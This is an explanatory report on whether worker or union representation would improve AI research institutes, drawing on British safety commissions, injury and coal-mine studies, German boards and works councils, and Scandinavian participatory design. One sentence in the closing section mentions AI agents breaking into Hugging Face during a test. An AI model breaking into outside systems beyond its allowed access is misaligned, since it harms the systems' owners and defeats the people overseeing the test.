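The AI Security Institute also studies how businesses come to depend on AI, which is closer to economic research than to research on pathogens. It could set up an advisory group for this work that includes a union member and has no access to classified tests. But the group would have no say in how the institute divided money and staff time between research on society and research on security.

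## What past cases show about workers' representation in safety, firms and research

Nobody has measured how having a workers' representative affects a body that studies advanced AI. The closest evidence comes from a British safety commission with union members, accident rates in unionised factories and mines, workers on company boards, and research projects that unions helped to run. The quality of this evidence varies widely, and one of the most quoted figures is among the least well supported.

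### A safety commission with union members

In 1974 Britain gave unions a share in running safety policy for most of the economy. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed an inquiry led by Lord Robens, a former head of the National Coal Board. The Act created a Health and Safety Commission with a chair and six to nine other members. Ministers appointed three members after consulting employers' organisations, three after consulting unions, and the rest after consulting local authorities and other bodies.

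The commission proposed regulations to ministers, approved codes of practice, and could arrange research and publish the results. Union nominees held governing seats on it, so they had a say in what the state studied. A separate Health and Safety Executive employed most of the inspectors. The commission could direct the executive's general work but not its enforcement of the law in a particular case, so a union nominee could press for more research on dust but couldn't order the prosecution of an employer during a pay dispute.

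Unions also gained a role in individual workplaces. Regulations made in 1977 let recognised unions appoint safety representatives, who could inspect the premises and investigate complaints. Any two of them could require the employer to set up a safety committee.

The commission lasted 34 years. Conservative governments closed two other national bodies on which unions and employers sat together, the Manpower Services Commission and the National Economic Development Council, but they kept this one. In April 2008 a Labour government merged the commission and the executive into a single body, which kept the name Health and Safety Executive. The law still requires consultation with unions on three appointments to its board and with employers on three others.

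British workplaces became much safer over the same period. In 1974, 651 employees died in accidents at work, and by 2007 the annual number had fallen by 73%. But many coal mines, steelworks and shipyards closed in those years, and the same Act gave employers new duties and brought separate inspectorates together. We can't know what would have happened if the Act hadn't given unions seats, so the commission's history doesn't show how many lives the union members saved, if any. It is good evidence, though, that unions and employers can run a safety body together for decades.

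In a more recent case, unions refused a seat on a government taskforce on health and safety regulation. In February 2026 Blair McDougall, a business minister, told a House of Lords committee that the government was working with unions on the complexity of health and safety guidance, according to the union-aligned magazine Hazards. Two weeks later Paul Nowak, general secretary of the TUC, corrected him in a letter, the TUC's *Evidence to the Industry and Regulators Committee* (2026). The business department had invited the TUC to join the taskforce and had offered a TUC official the post of vice-chair. The TUC declined because the taskforce was part of a wider plan to cut the regulatory "burden" on business by 25%.

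The TUC evidently thought that even a vice-chair would have little influence once ministers had settled the aim. It may also have worried that ministers would cite its presence as approval. A union offered a seat at an AI institute would have the same reasons to read the terms of reference before accepting.

### Injuries in factories and coal mines

British unions often claim that workplaces with union safety representatives and joint safety committees have less than half the serious injuries of those without. The TUC (2026) repeated the claim in a consultation response in July. The figure closely matches the results of *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995), which used a 1990 government-backed survey of British workplaces.

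Reilly and colleagues compared eight ways of managing safety across 432 private manufacturing sites, adjusting for size, industry, region and the make-up of the workforce. Nine years later, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran tried to reproduce the results from the same survey in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* (2004). The table gives both sets of estimates for four of the arrangements, in injuries per 1,000 employees.

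| Who deals with safety | Reilly and colleagues | Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions choose all employee members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Safety committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The large benefit almost disappeared in the second analysis, and none of the remaining differences in the table was statistically significant. Nichols and colleagues blamed the method used in the original model, which had 42 variables for 432 sites. Some categories contained only a handful of workplaces, so small changes in the sample could change the results.

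Even the original figures give only weak support for union seats. Committees with no union-chosen members did better than those with some, and nearly as well as those whose members were all chosen by unions. If the estimates were right, they would mostly support having a committee at all.

Nichols and colleagues then used a simpler model that grouped all the joint arrangements. It gave 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees under joint arrangements and 3.4 where managers decided alone, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a 1998 survey, they found almost no difference at first. When they allowed for the possibility that injuries also affect safety arrangements, the estimates became 26 for joint arrangements and 36 for managers alone. They concluded that employers shouldn't leave safety to managers alone, and that the data couldn't support anything more precise.

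By then the Health and Safety Commission had cited the 1995 paper in several policy documents. In one, it said that organisations with union safety committees had half the average injury rate, but Reilly and colleagues had compared them with workplaces that had no consultation, not with the average. The Commission, which had union and employer members, had repeated a convenient figure without checking it very carefully.

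Injuries may lead workers to unionise, which is a problem for nearly all research of this kind. Suppose miners at a dangerous pit join a union because the roof keeps falling in, and the union cuts the accident rate from 40 per 1,000 workers to 20. A safer pit nearby has no union and a rate of 10. Anyone who compares the two pits will find twice the accident rate at the unionised one and may conclude that the union made it more dangerous.

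In *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, Litwin (2000) found that unions "gravitate to accident-prone workplaces" and then reduce injuries there. Nichols and two colleagues were not persuaded by his statistics, which used only a fraction of the available cases. In a later paper, *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (Tasiran, Nichols and Walters, 2007), they described the results of such studies as often indeterminate, with unions sometimes apparently linked to danger.

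The strongest evidence that unions affect safety comes from American coal mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, studied 2,645 underground mines between 1993 and 2010. She adjusted for factors including a mine's size, age, productivity and past safety record, and in some analyses for the thickness of the coal. Unionised mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29% to 83% fewer deaths.

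Unionized mines also reported about 35% more injuries of other kinds. Morantz thinks this is because their miners report more of the injuries they suffer. A mine can't easily hide a death or a severed finger, but a miner with a bad back may keep quiet if he fears for his job, and a union makes it safer for him to speak. Earlier studies that counted all injuries together may therefore have made unionized mines look more dangerous than they were.

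If dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, as most researchers believe, Morantz's figures understate how much unions improved safety. But the figures could also overstate it, because a mine owner who spends little on safety may spend a lot on keeping the union out. The worst mines would then be non-union even if unions had no effect on safety.

Following the same mines before and after they gained or lost a union could settle this, but only about 6% of the mines changed status, and more than half of those went through a major disruption at around the same time, such as a collapse in production or a new owner. The estimate for deaths is also based on only 75 deaths in union mines and 278 in the others, and it was no longer statistically significant for 2005 to 2010, when only 65 union mines remained in the data. Other researchers can't easily check the work, because the US Energy Information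 Administration doesn't let Morantz share the records of which mines had unions.

The benefit for traumatic injuries was also confined to larger mines. Morantz suggests that unions in small mines may struggle to run active safety committees. Active committees inspect the mine themselves, accompany government inspectors and train miners. Under the union's agreement with a group of employers, they can also shut down a hazardous section in an extreme case, a power that an advisory seat in government does not provide.

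### Workers on German boards

Research on company boards can deal better with the selection problem because of a German political compromise. Many German companies have two boards. The executive board runs the business, while a supervisory board appoints and can dismiss the executives and takes part in major decisions. Codetermination, employees' legal right to share in running the company, gives workers some of the supervisory seats. From 1952, the law required nearly all stock corporations, even small ones, to let employees elect a third of the supervisory board.

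In 1994 the government wanted to abolish this requirement for worker directors in stock corporations with up to 500 employees. The opposition, which controlled the upper house, wanted to keep it. In late May they agreed that companies registered before August 10 would keep their worker directors for good, while newer ones wouldn't have any unless they grew past 500 employees. As a result, similar companies registered only weeks apart could be treated differently.

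*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) treated whether a company was founded before or after that date as close to random. It compared companies founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. The method would fail if owners had delayed registration to avoid worker directors, but the researchers found no jump in new companies after the cutoff and no change in the mix of industries. Older companies couldn't avoid the requirement by registering again. As a further check, the researchers looked at limited liability companies founded in the same periods, whose rules the reform hadn't changed.

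Jäger and colleagues found that worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. The estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and they could rule out an effect above 4% on what a firm pays comparable workers. The share of income going to labour didn't rise either. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, more capital and produced more per worker, although some economists had expected owners to invest less once workers could claim more of the proceeds.

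This comparison is much more convincing than those in the injury studies, but it covers a narrow case. Fewer than 7% of the newer stock corporations in the sample reached 500 employees, so the result comes mainly from small firms. Shareholders elected the other two-thirds of the board and could outvote the workers on any decision. The researchers measured wages and investment, but not whether worker directors noticed problems that other directors had missed.

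*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), a later review by two of the three researchers, describes similar results in other countries. After Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991, wages rose slightly and productivity rose more. A 2015 reform in France had similarly modest effects, although industrial relations there are much more hostile. Ten major reforms across 14 European countries produced no significant change in national wage growth or productivity, though such broad comparisons could easily miss a small effect.

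The Finnish case is more interesting for a research body. Firms and employees there negotiate the form of representation, and they usually settle on sharing information instead of giving workers much formal power. Jäger and Schoefer suspect that this kind of representation can raise productivity and make jobs more stable even when it doesn't change who has the power to decide. That mildly supports giving workers advisory seats. They also caution that many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, so a formal seat may add little there and could have a different effect in a country like the United States.

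### Works councils and new technology

German employees can also elect a works council, a committee that deals with the employer over daily matters such as working hours, monitoring and dismissals. Its members deal more directly with the introduction of new technology than company directors do. The best study so far, *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025), concerns industrial robots. It matches workers at plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers at other plants, separately for plants with and without a council.

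When factories brought in robots, workers became about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs, but only in plants with a works council. Older workers benefited most. Plants with councils still bought robots, chose better ones than other plants did, and had faster productivity growth afterwards. The share of workers in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher in plants with councils, and the gap widened to about 15 points while the robots were being introduced.

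Findeisen and colleagues also found that the effect on job security disappeared where replacement workers were scarce, presumably because those employers wanted to keep their staff anyway. Selection is again a problem, since a plant has a council only if its employees set one up, and the firms where they do may differ in other ways. Councils can also block a dismissal unless a labour court overrules them, so managers have a strong reason to listen to them.

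*Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 countries and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and certain software-based tools. Belloc and colleagues said that their findings could not be interpreted as causal. The correlation makes it harder to argue that representatives generally keep technology out, though firms with representatives may be larger or richer.

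Research on AI itself is at an earlier stage. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of managers at 440 German companies and works council members at 233 of them. Just over half of the councils took part in introducing new technology, but only 35% had a say at the planning stage, when companies make the main design decisions. The number of companies with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 in 2024 to 31 in 2025.

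The survey also bears on whether representatives know enough to contribute. About half of the councils (51%) had done nothing to build up their knowledge of AI, down from 70% a year earlier. German law lets a council bring in an outside expert on AI at the company's expense, but only 17% had used that right. In 28% of cases, council members said that they and management disagreed about what counted as AI. A right to paid expert help is evidently not enough if representatives don't use it or have to argue with management about when it applies.

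Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that employees accepted AI more readily where the works council was involved. But every company in the survey had a council, so the results offer no comparison with companies that lack one. Good relations between managers and staff could also explain the finding, since managers who get on well with their staff may both consult the council and choose better software. Companies can also bypass the councils. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026) draws on interviews to describe how human resources functions can end up outside the jurisdiction of local works councils.

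Employees can also have influence without representatives. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. People in jobs suited to generative AI were more likely to use it if they had a say in decisions at their workplace. The study measured workers' own influence, regardless of whether they had a union or a council. It covered how much they used AI, not how well they used it.

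Better evidence on works councils and AI may come from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project, which runs until September 2028. It is combining company records with new surveys of German employers to find out whether councils affect the kinds of AI that firms buy and how firms use it, a question the project describes as "largely unstudied".

### Research that unions helped to run

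Scandinavian unions helped direct research on computers, as well as sitting on boards. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union wanted to know how computerised planning and control systems would affect its members. It turned to Kristen Nygaard of the Norwegian Computing Center, who had helped invent Simula, the first object-oriented programming language. The project worked with union members at four companies and received public research money.

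Nygaard and his colleagues had planned to study the systems and write reports for the union. They came to think the reports would change very little, because local members couldn't do much with them. So they redefined a result as something the union did with the project's help. Members studied the systems in their own workplaces, wrote down what they wanted from them and prepared demands for their employers. The researchers supplied teaching material and technical advice.

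Norwegian unions and employers first made local agreements on computer systems, and in 1975 their national confederations signed one that covered much of the country's industry. Employers had to tell workers about new systems early and in language they could understand, and employees could elect a representative to deal with computer questions. Later versions became part of the confederations' main agreement.

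Most accounts of the project come from people who took part in it, and nobody compared the four companies with similar ones that had no project. Norway also had strong unions and employers who were used to negotiating with them. Without those conditions, the same research might have produced teaching material but no agreement.

Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. Unions could negotiate over the systems that employers bought, but suppliers had already designed those systems, often to save labour. The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, therefore tried to design a better system. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers from Sweden and Denmark, including Pelle Ehn and Morten Kyng, set out to build computer tools for laying out newspaper pages that would use typographers' skills.

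The typographers found it hard to comment on technical descriptions of software that didn't exist yet, so the researchers built mock-ups from cardboard, plywood and slides. A typographer could sit at a pretend screen, go through the steps of laying out a page and point out where the design went wrong. One mock-up was an empty box with "desktop laser printer" written on it. The mock-ups let people who knew the work but had no training in computing correct a design before it was built.

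UTOPIA worked with a Swedish company that was developing a commercial system, which the newspaper Aftonbladet tried out but which never became a commercial success. Within a few years, cheap desktop publishing software had spread through the industry, and journalists and designers could do much of the typographers' work themselves. UTOPIA didn't save the jobs it was meant to improve, but its methods spread widely as participatory design, and software designers around the world still test rough models of a product with its future users.

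The Norwegian project did more for union members because it resulted in rights they could use with any later software, while UTOPIA did more for design. Neither shows that giving a union a seat improves research on whether a technology is safe, since the Norwegian project was meant to build bargaining power and UTOPIA was meant to develop a product.

### What 1,500 workers wanted to automate

A large survey is a much cheaper way to collect workers' views. The TUC cited Stanford's work on what workers want from AI in its evidence to the Business and Trade Committee. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about the computer tasks in their own jobs. The workers rated how much they wanted an AI agent to take over each task, after thinking about whether they enjoyed it and whether they might lose their job. Separately,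 52 AI experts judged what the technology could do.

Workers favoured automating 46% of the 844 tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. In the arts, design and media, they favoured it for only 17%. Across occupations, the most common preference was for an equal partnership between the worker and the AI. The researchers then matched what start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator were building to the same tasks. About 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had relatively little desire to automate.

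A survey is clearly better than an advisory board with one union member for finding out which tasks people want to keep. Such a board could not have produced these results, because its union member might have known that illustrators disliked AI, but not that accountants would be glad to get rid of particular chores.

The survey is less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to ask about. Its tasks came from a government database of occupations, so workers couldn't easily report that the list left out the most important part of their job. It also asked what people wanted, and someone may want to automate a task without knowing how the software fails at it.

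Open questions and long interviews would help, and the Stanford researchers did record people talking about their work. A government institute could also copy UTOPIA and watch people use a trial version of the software. Surveys and trials together could gather most of what workers know about their jobs, though neither would let workers check whether the institute acted on it.

### How far the results carry over to AI

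The Health and Safety Commission is the closest of these cases to an AI safety body, and its division of labour would be easy to copy. A board with union and employer members could decide how much of an institute's budget went to research on work, while staff ran the tests. But the commission could also draw on union safety representatives in workplaces across the country. The AI Security Institute has no such network, and unions would have to build one for AI before their board member had much to report.

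In 1976 the British government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which included union nominees as well as scientists, to review laboratories' plans for genetic engineering. Companies worried about showing the group their commercial secrets, but it operated until 1984, when a committee under the Health and Safety Commission took over. The unions had an obvious reason to take part, because laboratory staff would have been the first to catch an escaped microbe. That reason doesn't apply to tests of whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon.

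The coal mine results apply better to AI companies than to government institutes. A union committee underground can see a cracked roof and stop the work. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a committee of engineers with the authority to stop a test because the model could reach the internet. Such a committee might have helped before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but a union official on a government board would not have known about the test. Morantz's finding about reporting does apply to governments. If hospitals with strong unions begin to report more AI errors than others, an institute should first check whether the other hospitals are underreporting.

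The record of German company boards is somewhat reassuring about secrecy. Worker directors have the same access to information as the shareholders' directors and the same legal duty to keep it confidential, and companies with worker directors invested at least as much as others. However, an AI institute may hold information far more dangerous than plans for a new factory, such as instructions for a nerve agent. Worker directors also usually cooperate, perhaps because they have a personal interest in the company's survival. A union official at an AI institute would not have the same interest, because he or she would keep his or her job if the institute failed.

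The Scandinavian projects and the Stanford survey are the most relevant cases for the AI Economics Institute because they were about ordinary work. The institute could ask trainee accountants to test an AI agent on realistic accounts and record where it went wrong. It would have to move faster than UTOPIA, since developers now release new models every few months. It also couldn't promise the trainees anything like the Norwegian agreement, because that depended on employers' willingness to sign.

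The economics institute could produce the missing evidence itself. If it planned 20 studies in a year, it could randomly choose ten for a union adviser to comment on before the researchers settled the design. Outside reviewers who didn't know which ten had been chosen could then judge the questions and methods of all 20, and the institute could record any delay. Twenty studies would be too few to detect a small improvement, but enough to show whether the advisers made a large difference and whether they delayed the work by weeks or by months.
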